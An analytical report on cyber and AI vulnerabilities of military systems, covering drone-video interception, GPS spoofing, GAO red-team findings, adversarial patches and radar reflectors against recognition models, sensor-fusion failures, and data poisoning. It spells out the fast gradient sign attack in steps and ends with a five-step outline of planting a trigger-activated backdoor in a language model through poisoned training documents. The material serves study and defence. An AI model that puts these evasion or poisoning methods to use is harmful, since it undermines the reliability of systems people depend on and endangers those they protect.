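A radio receiver has to accept signals from outside, so an attacker within range already has some access to it. A transmitter can give information away to anyone with a suitable antenna. GAO pointed out that radio and radar receivers are possible ways into a weapon, which programme officials tended to overlook. Several told GAO that weapons were more secure than other systems and typically had no direct internet connection.

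In December 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Iraqi militants had recorded video from American drones with SkyGrabber, a $26 program sold for capturing satellite downloads. US forces found the recordings on the militants' laptops. The drones sent their video unencrypted, so the militants could record it without breaking into any system. According to the newspaper, American officials had known of the weakness since the campaign in Bosnia in the 1990s, but had assumed that local opponents wouldn't know how to exploit it.

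That misjudged attackers' capability, which had become much cheaper to acquire in the meantime. Encryption prevents interception, but adding it to aircraft already in service is slow, and *Wired* reported in 2012 that at least half of the Predator and Reaper fleet still lacked full encryption. Officials said they had no evidence that militants had taken control of a drone, and it isn't publicly known whether the video ever helped anyone escape a strike.

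Besides eavesdropping, attackers can transmit radio signals that block or falsify satellite navigation. A receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. These signals are very faint after travelling about 20,000 kilometres, so a much closer transmitter can overpower them. A jammer drowns them out with noise, and the receiver can report that it has lost its position. A spoofer transmits imitations with altered timing, so the receiver calculates a wrong position that may look normal. Delaying one signal by a millionth of a second, for example, makes its satellite seem about 300 metres further away, because radio waves travel that far in that time.

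Anyone can imitate the basic civil signals because their format is public. The encrypted military signals are far harder to forge, though an enemy can still jam them. Designers can also add antennas that reject signals from the wrong direction, or motion sensors that reveal when the calculated position jumps implausibly.

Both sides have used spoofing in the war in Ukraine. In November 2023 Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, wrote of a national system called Pokrova that would replace genuine navigation signals with false ones. Ukrainian officials have since credited electronic warfare with sending Russian attack drones off course, some of them into Belarus. It is unclear how many of these drones were spoofed. The Ukrainian air force counts many drones as "lost" without giving a cause, and the total probably includes jammed drones, unarmed decoys and some that failed. Russia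 has responded with antennas that are harder to spoof, so a success rate from one year may not hold in the next.

American tests suggest that radio attacks can work against well-funded forces too. DOT&E reported that in fiscal year 2023, "relatively simple" cyberattacks by radio caused critical disruptions to missions. Two years later, the office and the Air Force were examining how attackers could exploit aircraft transponders and data links, but the annual report gives no results.

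### Insiders and visitors

Insiders already have access that other attackers must work to gain. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks onto rewritable discs and took them out. The networks had no connection to the internet, but this air gap didn't stop Manning because her job gave her direct access to them.

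Vetting reduces the chance of employing a malicious insider, though it is very hard to estimate how often insiders turn against their employer. Limiting each account to the access its user needs reduces what one insider can do. Logs also help, but only if somebody reads them. In several of the test reports that GAO reviewed, a system had recorded the testers' activity but its operators had never looked at the logs.

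A near-sider needs a few minutes alone with the right equipment. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E sponsored nine missions in which teams tried to physically enter secure military facilities. According to DOT&E, the teams found weaknesses at multiple sites that would have let an intruder go on to attack the computers. DOT&E then helped the owners find remedies. The public report omits how many missions succeeded and what the teams could have reached.

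### How far testers got between 2012 and 2017

GAO reviewed reports of cyber tests that military testers ran between 2012 and 2017 on selected weapons still under development, mostly in the later stages. It also interviewed officials from nine major programmes. Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing in those years had what GAO calls mission-critical vulnerabilities. GAO uses "vulnerabilities" in the broad sense, but the testers had often reached the weaknesses and exploited them, so many were also vulnerabilities in the stricter sense, at least for attackers with the same access.

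In one case, two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official warned GAO against giving such times much weight, since a determined enemy could spend months on a password and a few hours would make no difference. But the nine seconds do show how little skill it took to guess the password. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software with its original password, which testers looked up on the internet.

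Once inside, one team could watch the operators' screens live and manipulate the system. Another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. A third downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. Scanning, a basic technique for finding out what is running on a network, shut down parts of some systems, and in one case the testers had to stop for safety reasons.

Operators often failed to notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because it often crashed anyway. Elsewhere, an intrusion alarm worked correctly but was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it. Poor detection and slow repairs both give an attacker more time. One programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 weaknesses that an earlier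 assessment had found, and the next team used the unfixed ones to take control again.

Some programme officials discounted these results, saying that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would have, and had asked the programme office for design details. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that enemies don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra help simulated the knowledge of a moderate or advanced attacker.

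The officials were partly right. A test that starts with the design documents shows little about what an amateur could do. But it fairly imitates an attack by a state that has stolen those documents, and the Defense Science Board had already reported heavy losses of design information. Keeping the design secret also would not have protected a system with a default password.

The tests also understated what real attackers could do. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Testers generally did not test industrial control systems or look for counterfeit parts. In one test they could not attack a contractor's corporate network, although the weapon used it, and in another they had to stay off classified networks. Because time was short, they looked for the easiest way in and did not try to list every weakness.

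Other officials had no test results but believed their systems were secure because they had installed the required security controls. Some of their programmes had never had a cyber assessment.

These findings are evidence that serious and easily exploited weaknesses were common in new American weapons late in their development. They do not give a failure rate for weapons in service, because GAO chose its nine programmes for variety, not to represent the whole force, and a programme could still repair its weaknesses before the weapon reached the troops.

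### What has changed since

Defences have probably improved. In the year to September 2025, DOT&E supported more than 70 assessments and reported that the Pentagon's red teams are finding it harder to gain and keep access. Navy ships reported more of the staged attacks when they had a team of cyber defenders aboard and responses planned in advance. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, got better at combining warnings from separate networks. DOT&E also assessed the Joint Fires Network, a new system for coordinating long-range strikes, six times, early enough for its developers to fix problems.

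But it is hard to tell how much of the red teams' difficulty comes from better defence. DOT&E also says the teams need more resources to increase their capability and capacity, and a shortage of resources could itself make networks harder for them to breach. According to ExecutiveGov, the office had already found networks harder to breach in fiscal 2018, when it described a gap between the red teams and advanced adversaries. Measuring progress accurately would require red teams that improve as fast as real attackers.

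Weapons procurement has improved less evenly. Since 2014 the Pentagon has explicitly applied its cybersecurity policies to weapons, which many officials had previously considered exempt. A later GAO audit, covered in Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*, found progress in several areas, but the contracts it reviewed omitted the security requirements or stated them unclearly. Contractors have little reason to build in protection that their contracts don't require.

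GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes were completing cyber assessments before the decisions those assessments should inform. Among faster-track programmes, which are meant to produce results within five years, only 4 of 19 had done their assessments on time or planned to, compared with 3 of 12 a year earlier. Most programmes also had no strategy for "zero trust", the principle that a network should verify every access request, including those from inside. But more were adopting it than the year before, and the Pentagon had not yet issued zero-trust guidance specifically for weapons.

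Two key cyber tests in the project to give the B-52 bomber new engines are planned for after production has begun, when weaknesses are harder to fix. The programme office says two test aircraft will have been flying for 18 months before work starts on the first production aircraft. But test flights that can reveal a faulty engine may still miss a way for attackers to get into its software.

Independent oversight has shrunk as well. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to cut its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The programme that sends red teams into military exercises lost a much smaller share, going from 10 civilian positions to 5 and back to 9. The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in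 2025, partly for reasons other than the staff cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the auditors' conclusion that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". These figures show that weaknesses are more likely to go unnoticed, but not that any weapon has become easier to attack.

### Classified results

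Most of the evidence needed to determine how exposed these weapons are is secret. The Navy tested the cyber defences of its new *John Lewis* class of refuelling ships in fiscal year 2023. DOT&E's public entry on the ships says they do their supply job well, but refers readers to a classified report for the cyber findings. Its entry on the Tomahawk cruise missile does the same for upgrades to the missile's planning and control systems. GAO left the weapons' names out of its 2018 examples and was deliberately vague about some details.

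Outsiders therefore cannot tell which weapons failed, which have since been repaired, whether newer designs do better than older ones, or what share of attacks by each route succeeded. Nearly all the public evidence is American. Other countries publish much less, which is not evidence that their weapons are more or less secure.

A few military systems with reported cybersecurity risks have been named publicly. The security researcher Olejnik, in *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, cites a declassified Pentagon briefing from 2021 that reported such risks in a missile warning system, a tactical radio, a guided missile and the B-2 bomber. He infers that the weaknesses were serious. This is plausible, but the technical details remain classified, and "risks" could mean anything from incomplete paperwork to a way to ground the bomber.

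### Does isolation protect a weapon?

Supporters of isolation argue that an attacker cannot exploit a weakness that is out of reach. Olejnik quotes a study from Saint-Cyr, the French military academy, according to which weapons have few openings for cyberattackers because they have limited connections and use unusual technology. But Olejnik himself considers it almost certain that weapons contain flaws much like those in other information systems. The computer security writer Bruce Schneier has made a similar case about American military systems.

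These positions are compatible because one concerns access and the other susceptibility. Suppose, to take invented figures, that an attacker who reaches a weapon's software has a 90% chance of taking it over. If the attacker has a 50% chance of reaching it through a network, the attack has a 45% chance of success. An air gap that lowers the chance of access to 5% lowers the chance of success to 4.5%, even if no flaws are fixed. But if technicians then start connecting an infected laptop every month, access may become as likely as before, which would cancel the benefit.

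The public evidence on susceptibility favours Olejnik and Schneier. Many weapons use commercial and open-source software and inherit its flaws, and the default passwords that testers found are a common mistake in ordinary offices. "No better" is a reasonable judgement rather than a measurement, because the evidence does not compare the number of flaws in weapons with the number in civilian software. Military software can be better, though. In a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, engineers used mathematical proofs to rule out whole classes of error in the core software of an unmanned helicopter. A red team that started with control of a less critical part of the helicopter's computer could not break into the flight controls, but most weapons don't have software of that kind.

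An air gap still keeps out many weaker attackers and makes the rest commit more resources. Olejnik accepts that attackers can bypass air gaps, but he thinks it would be difficult to keep access reliable enough to prepare and carry out an attack. Stuxnet's developers managed it with extensive knowledge of one plant, which is beyond most criminals and many states.

An air gap protects a system less well when the owner is wrong about how isolated the system is. Experts told GAO that programmes had generally not understood all the ways in which information flows into and out of their weapons. Owners who believe in an air gap may also postpone updates and skip tests, which makes the software easier to exploit for anyone who does reach it. And some weapons can't do their job if they are isolated. A remotely piloted drone has to receive commands by radio, and most drones also rely on satellite navigation,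 so an enemy with a transmitter has a route to the drone even if it has no AI component.

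## Deceiving the sensors and classifiers of military AI

When a drone recognises targets with a trained model, an attacker can also interfere with it by changing how those targets look. Altering a tank's appearance changes the model's input and requires no password or transmitter. Armies have long used paint, nets and dummy tanks to deceive human observers. Against a trained model, an attacker can also calculate which change will mislead it, and that change may be a pattern that wouldn't fool a person.

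### How an evasion attack works

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. The model turns these numbers into a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. During training, an algorithm measures the model's error with a loss function, whose value is large when the model is wrong. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

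An attacker does the same calculation but keeps the parameters fixed and asks how the loss would change if each pixel did. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, L the loss, ∇ₓL the gradient with respect to the pixels, and ε a small number that limits the change. The attack has three steps.

1. Run a picture of a tank through the model and calculate the loss for the label "tank".
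2. Calculate, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise or lower that loss.
3. Brighten by ε every pixel that raises the loss when brighter, and darken the others by ε.

Stronger methods repeat these steps many times with smaller changes. The changes can be tiny because an image has so many pixels. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that neural networks often behave almost linearly, so small changes add up. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. If each number affects the "tank" score with a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, changing every number by 0.01 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.03. Researchers don't fully agree on why networks are vulnerable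 to such small changes, and the same survey elsewhere attributes the vulnerability to the networks' non-linearity.

This calculation requires the model's parameters, which an enemy would rarely have. But the enemy can train a substitute model for the same task, calculate the attack on the substitute and use it against the real target. This often works, probably because models trained on similar pictures rely on similar features. It tends to work less well when the two models have different training data or designs.

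Changing the pixels directly requires access to the camera or the network behind it. An attacker with that access could often do something more destructive. On the battlefield, the attacker usually has to change the object itself, with paint, stickers or reflectors, and then has no control over the light, the distance or the camera's angle. The calculation has to allow for this. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, search for a printed patch that minimises

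highest vehicle confidence + 0.01 × unprintable colours + 2.5 × abrupt colour changes

The second term penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and the third favours smooth patterns. The search also varies the patch's size, rotation and brightness at random, so that the patch doesn't depend on one exact view.

### The RAND study

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, published the main earlier study of whether such attacks would work in a war. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined an army trying to hide a valuable object from American surveillance. The Americans used AI to sort through ordinary camera images, radar images and intercepted voice communications, and people checked whatever the AI reported.

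**Knowledge of the model.** The researchers first measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the target model. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures of cars, dogs, ships and other objects. The network labelled 73% of new pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, varying how much information the attacker had.

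| What the attacker knows | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 65 points | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 points | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| None of these | 55 points | 18% |

The collection has ten classes of equal size, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Even the attacker with no knowledge reduced the model's accuracy to little better than that. When the researchers blurred that attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, accuracy rose only to 20%.

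Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to keep its parameters and training data secret, but secrecy made only a ten-point difference in this test. They concede that knowing the details gave the attacker a minor advantage, and they expect the result to vary. The advantage could well be larger against a military model. CIFAR-10 is very uniform, so the attacker could easily train a similar substitute, but an enemy may have few pictures like those from an American surveillance aircraft. The attacker in this test could also alter every pixel.

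Two defences had major drawbacks. One split the training data among three models and kept two in reserve in case a thief stole the first. Each model was weaker, with 10–12% accuracy under the no-knowledge attack, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The other defence scrambled the pixels in a secret way before the model processed them. This made attacks much less effective, but the model lost about 20% of its accuracy on normal pictures.

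For the physical test, the researchers drove a Jeep with printed patches on it around a desert site while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet (120 metres). They tested three detection models, which locate objects in a scene as well as labelling them, and gave the attacker full knowledge of each. Patches added digitally to images cut detection almost to zero, but the printed patches worked only at some heights. From about 100 feet, for example, they caused the models to detect the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns, and the models detected the Jeep correctly again.

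The researchers concluded that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a patch at least as large as a football field, which would rule out hiding moving vehicles. But the 100-foot limit is specific to their camera and patches. A patch's effect depends on how many pixels it covers, and a longer lens could make a Jeep and its patch appear just as large from 25,000 feet. Their argument is stronger if the defender follows their advice and trains a model to recognise vehicles from very few pixels, because the patch then covers even fewer. A surveillance aircraft may also look from the side, where a roof patch is hard to see.

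Zhang and colleagues add that even a patch that works 99% of the time would fail to hide a moving vehicle. In video with 30 frames a second, if the patch fails in one frame out of 100, the model should identify the vehicle every 100 ÷ 30 = 3.3 seconds on average. They note that this assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning failure in one frame doesn't make failure in the next more likely.

But neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. On average, one frame in 100 is still revealing, but the revealing frames come in clusters with long gaps between them. In the following figures, the success rate stays at 99% and only the duration of each success or failure changes.

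| Each success or failure lasts for | Chance of staying hidden for 10 seconds | Chance of staying hidden for a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 5% | Almost zero |
| One second | 90% | 55% |
| The drone's whole pass | 99% | 99% |

The truth is probably between the extremes. A drone that circles its target changes its viewing angle and gets new chances to recognize the target despite the patch. But in Woo and Lee's results, a patch's effect varied with the car and the light, which stay the same for many frames. The 3.3-second figure is therefore unreliable as a prediction, though a patch does have to keep working for as long as anyone is watching. No physical test described here came close to 99%.

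**Reflectors against radar.** Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image from the echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. It works at night and through cloud, but people find the images hard to read, so automatic recognition is attractive. An attacker can add bright spots to the image with corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send the radar's pulse straight back.

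The researchers tested this only in simulation. Their model scored 57% on mean average precision, which measures how well a model finds vehicles and identifies their type. A simulated reflector one foot wide, placed at the centre of each vehicle, cut the score to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, it scored 56%.

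They concluded that reflectors are a poor way to hide, since the bright spots attract attention and might prompt the defender to send a camera. An enemy could instead transmit false echoes, but these could fool human analysts as well as AI, so they would exploit the radar rather than the model. Retraining may not protect the model against an enemy who moves the reflectors, because the model learned to handle the same arrangement that it faced in the test.

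**Disguising a voice.** The last test used software that identifies speakers in intercepted audio. The software identified the speaker correctly 82% of the time on average in Mandarin recordings of 100 people.

| Change to the recording | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated noise (the Carlini-Wagner attack) | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Sampling rate reduced by 10% | 32% |

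Listeners didn't notice the reduction in the sampling rate, which is the number of measurements of the sound per second. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that simple methods can beat sophisticated ones. But the comparison was unfair to the sophisticated attack, because RAND tested it on software that identifies speakers, and its inventors designed it to make software transcribe the wrong words. In that task, it can succeed every time if the attacker knows the model and can insert the noise digitally. It failed when the researchers played the sound into a microphone and sent it by radio.

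They took speech attacks more seriously than the other attacks. They cite FAKEBOB, a newer method that needs no knowledge of the model's internals and succeeded 70–100% of the time over the air, though typically in a quiet room with the speaker next to the microphone. The sampling-rate result also shows a serious weakness in the AI, since a human listener would still have recognised the voice. The defender could probably fix it by training the model on several sampling rates.

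Zhang and colleagues at RAND judged that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. The attacker needs considerable knowledge, the physical changes are often impractical, and cheaper methods may work better. The decision rule for attackers applies here too, because an army that can hide a missile launcher in a barn has little reason to pay for an adversarial patch. The researchers also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that their inventors had shown only favourable examples.

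The study covered only hiding. It left out decoys, which make a model report something that isn't there, and attacks by someone already inside the network. It used public data and imaginary military systems, and the researchers warned that results depend on the model. Real American systems may be better trained, or they may have weaknesses that the tests couldn't reveal.

### Has newer work overturned RAND's view?

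Experiments since 2022 weaken some of the details, but none of the experiments described here hid a military vehicle from a military recognition system under field conditions.

Woo and Lee present the clearest challenge to the 100-foot limit. They report that paper patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs worked against an object detector viewing them from a building about 40 metres high and from a drone at about 60 metres (roughly 200 feet). In the street below the building, the detector's confidence that a car was present fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In the drone test it fell to between 21% and 75%, depending on the car and the light. The attacker knew everything about the detector, an older model called YOLOv3.

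These flights may not be new, because the table of physical results credits Du and colleagues, whose *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) uses the same measure. The results still show that 100 feet is not a general limit, but they probably predate the RAND study. A fall in confidence also doesn't show how often the detector missed the car, because that depends on the confidence threshold for reporting a car.

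Other parts of the paper support RAND. In digital tests, patches on the ground around the car were the most effective, cutting the detector's confidence by 86%. In the street, they worked less well than roof patches and left the detector with 43–75% of its confidence. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes in the view weakened the effect.

They also compared the calculated roof patch with a random pattern in the same place. In the digital test, the detector's average precision was 56% without a patch, 20% with the random one and 6% with the calculated one. So 36 of the 50 points lost came from covering the roof, almost regardless of the pattern. The calculated patch had a clearer advantage in lowering the detector's confidence, which fell by 73%, compared with 29% for the random patch. An army that wants to hide trucks from a detector like this one might get much of the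 benefit from a cheap tarpaulin.

Many drones carry infrared cameras, which record heat rather than reflected light. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out that attackers therefore can't simply reuse a painted texture. They can attach hot or cold material, but according to *AdvDyn* (2026), fixed thermal patches work poorly outdoors because their edges blur and their temperature drifts. *AdvDyn* proposes an electrically controlled patch that can change how strongly it radiates heat.

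A simpler idea is to build the pattern from materials that radiate differently at the same temperature. The radiation from a surface is

j = εσT⁴

where T is the temperature, σ a constant and ε now stands for emissivity, the share of the maximum possible heat radiation that the material gives off. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, combine coated aluminium, with an emissivity of about 0.15, and ceramics, at about 0.90. The ceramic radiates six times as much whatever the weather, and the attacker can choose the colours separately to fool an ordinary camera too.

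This assumes that the vehicle is warmer than its surroundings and emits more radiation than it reflects. A surface with low emissivity also reflects heat from its surroundings, so the pattern may fade on a vehicle that has been parked with its engine off. Huang and colleagues report that the patch deceived detectors that combine visible and infrared images, but only in simulation.

**Radar.** The evidence here is weaker still. According to *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), nobody has physically demonstrated this kind of attack on radar recognition. The paper simulates four reflectors on and around a military vehicle, in positions that should work even if the attacker doesn't know the radar's viewing direction. These reflectors caused a classifier to misidentify the vehicle in 69.1% of images, compared with 7.4% for four randomly placed reflectors that covered the same directions.

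RAND had also searched for the best positions, but only for three reflectors in a few images. In the newer simulation, eight reflectors raised the rate to 82.2%. An attacker who knew the exact viewing angle needed only one reflector to reach 99.2%. Reflectors positioned to fool one substitute model also fooled another model 76.9% of the time, though positions chosen using most other substitutes worked less often.

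The attack would be hard to carry out in practice. The attacker has to know the radar's specifications and mount each reflector precisely, perhaps where it would block a hatch or a sight. If the vehicle moves relative to its background, the crew may have to realign the reflectors. Lemeire and colleagues also ignore radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull. Their main results don't include a classifier retrained on reflectors, the defence that worked in RAND's test.

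### GARD and SABER

Two DARPA programmes might have settled the question. The earlier one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), developed defences. DARPA warned on its *GARD* page that attacks were becoming more complex while requiring less knowledge of the target. One of GARD's goals, according to DARPA (2021), was a testbed for measuring how well defences work.

DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that GARD was winding down and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Researchers in the programme had also worked with Google on new algorithms and released open-source tools. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, called the defences state of the art and gave, as an example of an attack, a sticker that could make a model mistake a tank for a school bus. GARD is evidence that the Pentagon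 took the problem seriously, but the article doesn't show that the programme solved it, because it includes no figures on how well the defences protected any military system.

The later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones in realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* page says that researchers have usually tested attacks in simulation or well-controlled surroundings, and that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. It therefore calls the security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown".

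SABER also examines more than the model. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that an enemy could manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the development process. He said in a DARPA article that researchers hadn't fully explored how an enemy might combine such attacks. For example, jamming could force a drone to rely on its camera just as it approaches a painted target.

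The SABER plan called for four months of preparation and nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, then a repeat of the exercises with drones. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. No SABER results appear to be public yet, and the most useful ones may well be classified.

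DARPA's "largely unknown" is more cautious than RAND's "less risk", and probably the better verdict for the battlefield as a whole. RAND gave good reasons to think that calculated patches are an expensive and unreliable way to hide, but it did not show that military recognition systems are hard to fool by other means.

### Deception in the field

The best-known wartime case used car tyres rather than a calculated pattern. In 2023, satellite images showed tyres laid across the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Some observers thought they were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. Others suggested they were meant to confuse missiles that compare their seeker's image with a stored picture of the target. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported the second explanation, saying that tyres on the wings make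 it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft.

The evidence that Russia used the tyres is strong, because they are visible in the images. The evidence about their purpose is moderate. Moore was in a position to know, but Russia hasn't explained the tyres, and they could serve both purposes. There is no good public evidence about their effect. Nobody has published a case in which a missile or drone missed an aircraft because of tyres, or a test of the weapons Ukraine uses against aircraft with and without them. Footage from Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 showed drones reaching aircraft with tyres on them, but human pilots apparently steered many of those drones, so the footage is weak evidence about how tyres affect automatic recognition.

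The idea is still plausible. A model learns what bombers look like from pictures of bombers without tyres on them, so a large change to their outline or texture may cause it to misidentify them. The attacker needs no gradient and no substitute model. Tyres cost almost nothing, and ground crews can move them when the enemy retrains its model.

US Marines also evaded a robot's detection software in a test described in Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent days training the software on Marines walking about, and then eight Marines tried to reach the robot without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. This is a second-hand account of one early system, not a measured failure rate, but it illustrates how easily people can defeat a model with a trick it wasn't trained on.

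Decoys have a better record in war, though mostly against humans. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, according to Ukrainian officials. Russian drone operators had apparently mistaken the copies for real launchers. The officials had an interest in exaggerating, and there is no sign that AI chose the targets. Still, a copy that fools a drone operator may also fool a classifier trained on similar images.

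RAND's decision to leave out decoys therefore matters a good deal. An army that uses decoys can succeed without staying hidden in every frame if it produces enough false reports to waste its enemy's missiles or overwhelm the people who check the AI's output. The defender could retrain the model on pictures of the decoys, as Zhang and colleagues note, but only after someone discovers that they are fakes.

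### Sensor fusion and how it fails

Fusion means combining reports from several sensors before deciding what is there. A printed patch doesn't change a vehicle's radar echo or its radio transmissions, so an attacker has to find separate ways to deceive the camera, the radar and the radio receiver at the same time. Zhang and colleagues consider fusion one of the best defences. They also recommend a version that needs only one camera. The defender enlarges and shrinks each image and runs models suited to each size, because a patch designed for one scale often fails at another.

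The benefit depends on the rule for combining reports. As an invented example, suppose that each of three sensors misses a real tank 30% of the time and reports a tank in an empty field 5% of the time, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Misses a real tank | Reports a false tank |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 30% | 5% |
| Report if any of the three detects a tank | 2.7% | 14.3% |
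| Report if at least two detect a tank | 21.6% | 0.7% |

The "any sensor" rule is very good at finding hidden tanks but easy to flood with decoys. A majority vote resists false reports but barely reduces the number of missed tanks.

Sensor errors are seldom fully independent. If something such as a thick roof defeats all three sensors in 10% of cases, the "any sensor" rule misses about 12% of tanks instead of 2.7%. Some camouflage nets block the view, hide heat and weaken radar echoes. Visible and infrared cameras record the same surface, so a single patch of mixed materials might fool both.

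The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how several sensors can fail without an attacker. The self-driving test car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the official investigation and found that two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly. They infer that the software relied on detections from individual sensors as they arrived, without properly combining them.

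In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, Uber's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. For military systems, Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend keeping a running record of each object rather than taking a simple vote.

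An attacker can also try to make different sensors detect the same false object. A fusion system normally rejects an object that the lidar detects but the camera doesn't. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes to defeat this check by projecting an infrared laser at the camera while sending false returns to the lidar, so that both detect an object in the same place. In a similar experiment, *SoK* (2026) found that a fusion system accepted a nonexistent pedestrian with a score of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car further away.

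Both experiments fed the software the outputs that such an attack would produce, without building the lasers. They show that fusion software can accept false data when the sensors agree, but not that anyone could produce such data for a moving vehicle at a useful distance. Decoys are a much simpler way to make sensors agree on something false. A dummy tank with a heater inside and metal reflectors on its hull can resemble a real tank in camera, infrared and radar data at once, whether a person or a model interprets the results.

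## Corrupting the data that military AI learns from and reads

A dummy tank can deceive only the systems that observe it, but corrupt training data can affect every copy of a model trained on it. An attacker can tamper with the training data, plant something in the material a deployed system takes in, or query a deployed model repeatedly and study its answers.

### Who can reach the data

According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, the American command software Maven searches information from satellites, data brokers, the military's own drones and sensors, and social media. These sources differ greatly in who can alter them.

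| Source of the data | Who can reach training data | Who can reach what a deployed system takes in | Who can send repeated queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Anyone who publishes pages that the developer collects | Anyone who posts where the system looks | Anyone with an account, if the system uses a public model |
| Commercial seller | The seller's staff, its own sources, and anyone who breaks into its network | The same people, for as long as the seller delivers data | Other customers, if the seller offers them the same model |
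| Own sensors | An enemy who controls what the sensors record, or an insider | The same people | An enemy who can provoke a reaction and observe it |

The open web is the easiest source for an attacker to reach. CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) describes a network of fake local news sites, covering 14 US states, that already targets the programs that collect text for chatbots. The aim was apparently to make chatbots favour certain candidates. The network is good evidence of motive and access, but not of any effect on a chatbot's answers.

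An enemy who knows that a military's sensors are watching can corrupt even the data the military collects itself. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, give the example of an army that paints a red star on every armoured vehicle it expects an opponent to photograph. The opponent trains a classifier on the pictures, and the classifier learns that enemy armour has red stars. When war begins, the army removes the stars, which makes its vehicles harder to detect. The army could also paint stars on civilian vehicles so that the opponent fires on them.

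For the trick to work, the army would have to keep the stars on nearly all its vehicles for years, because if the training pictures included unmarked vehicles, the model would learn that the star doesn't matter. The opponent could also defeat the trick by checking what the model relies on, or by adding older pictures to the training data.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

The red star is a crude form of poisoning. With a language model, an attacker who wants a backdoor would typically proceed as follows.

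1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a rare phrase, and the behaviour that should follow it.
2. The attacker writes documents that connect the two and puts them where the developer is likely to collect them.
3. The developer trains the model to predict the next word in each document. The poisoned documents strengthen the link between trigger and behaviour. Ordinary documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken it.
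4. The developer tests the model on normal inputs, and it behaves normally.
5. After deployment, the trigger turns up in something the model reads, either because the attacker put it there or because it occurs naturally.

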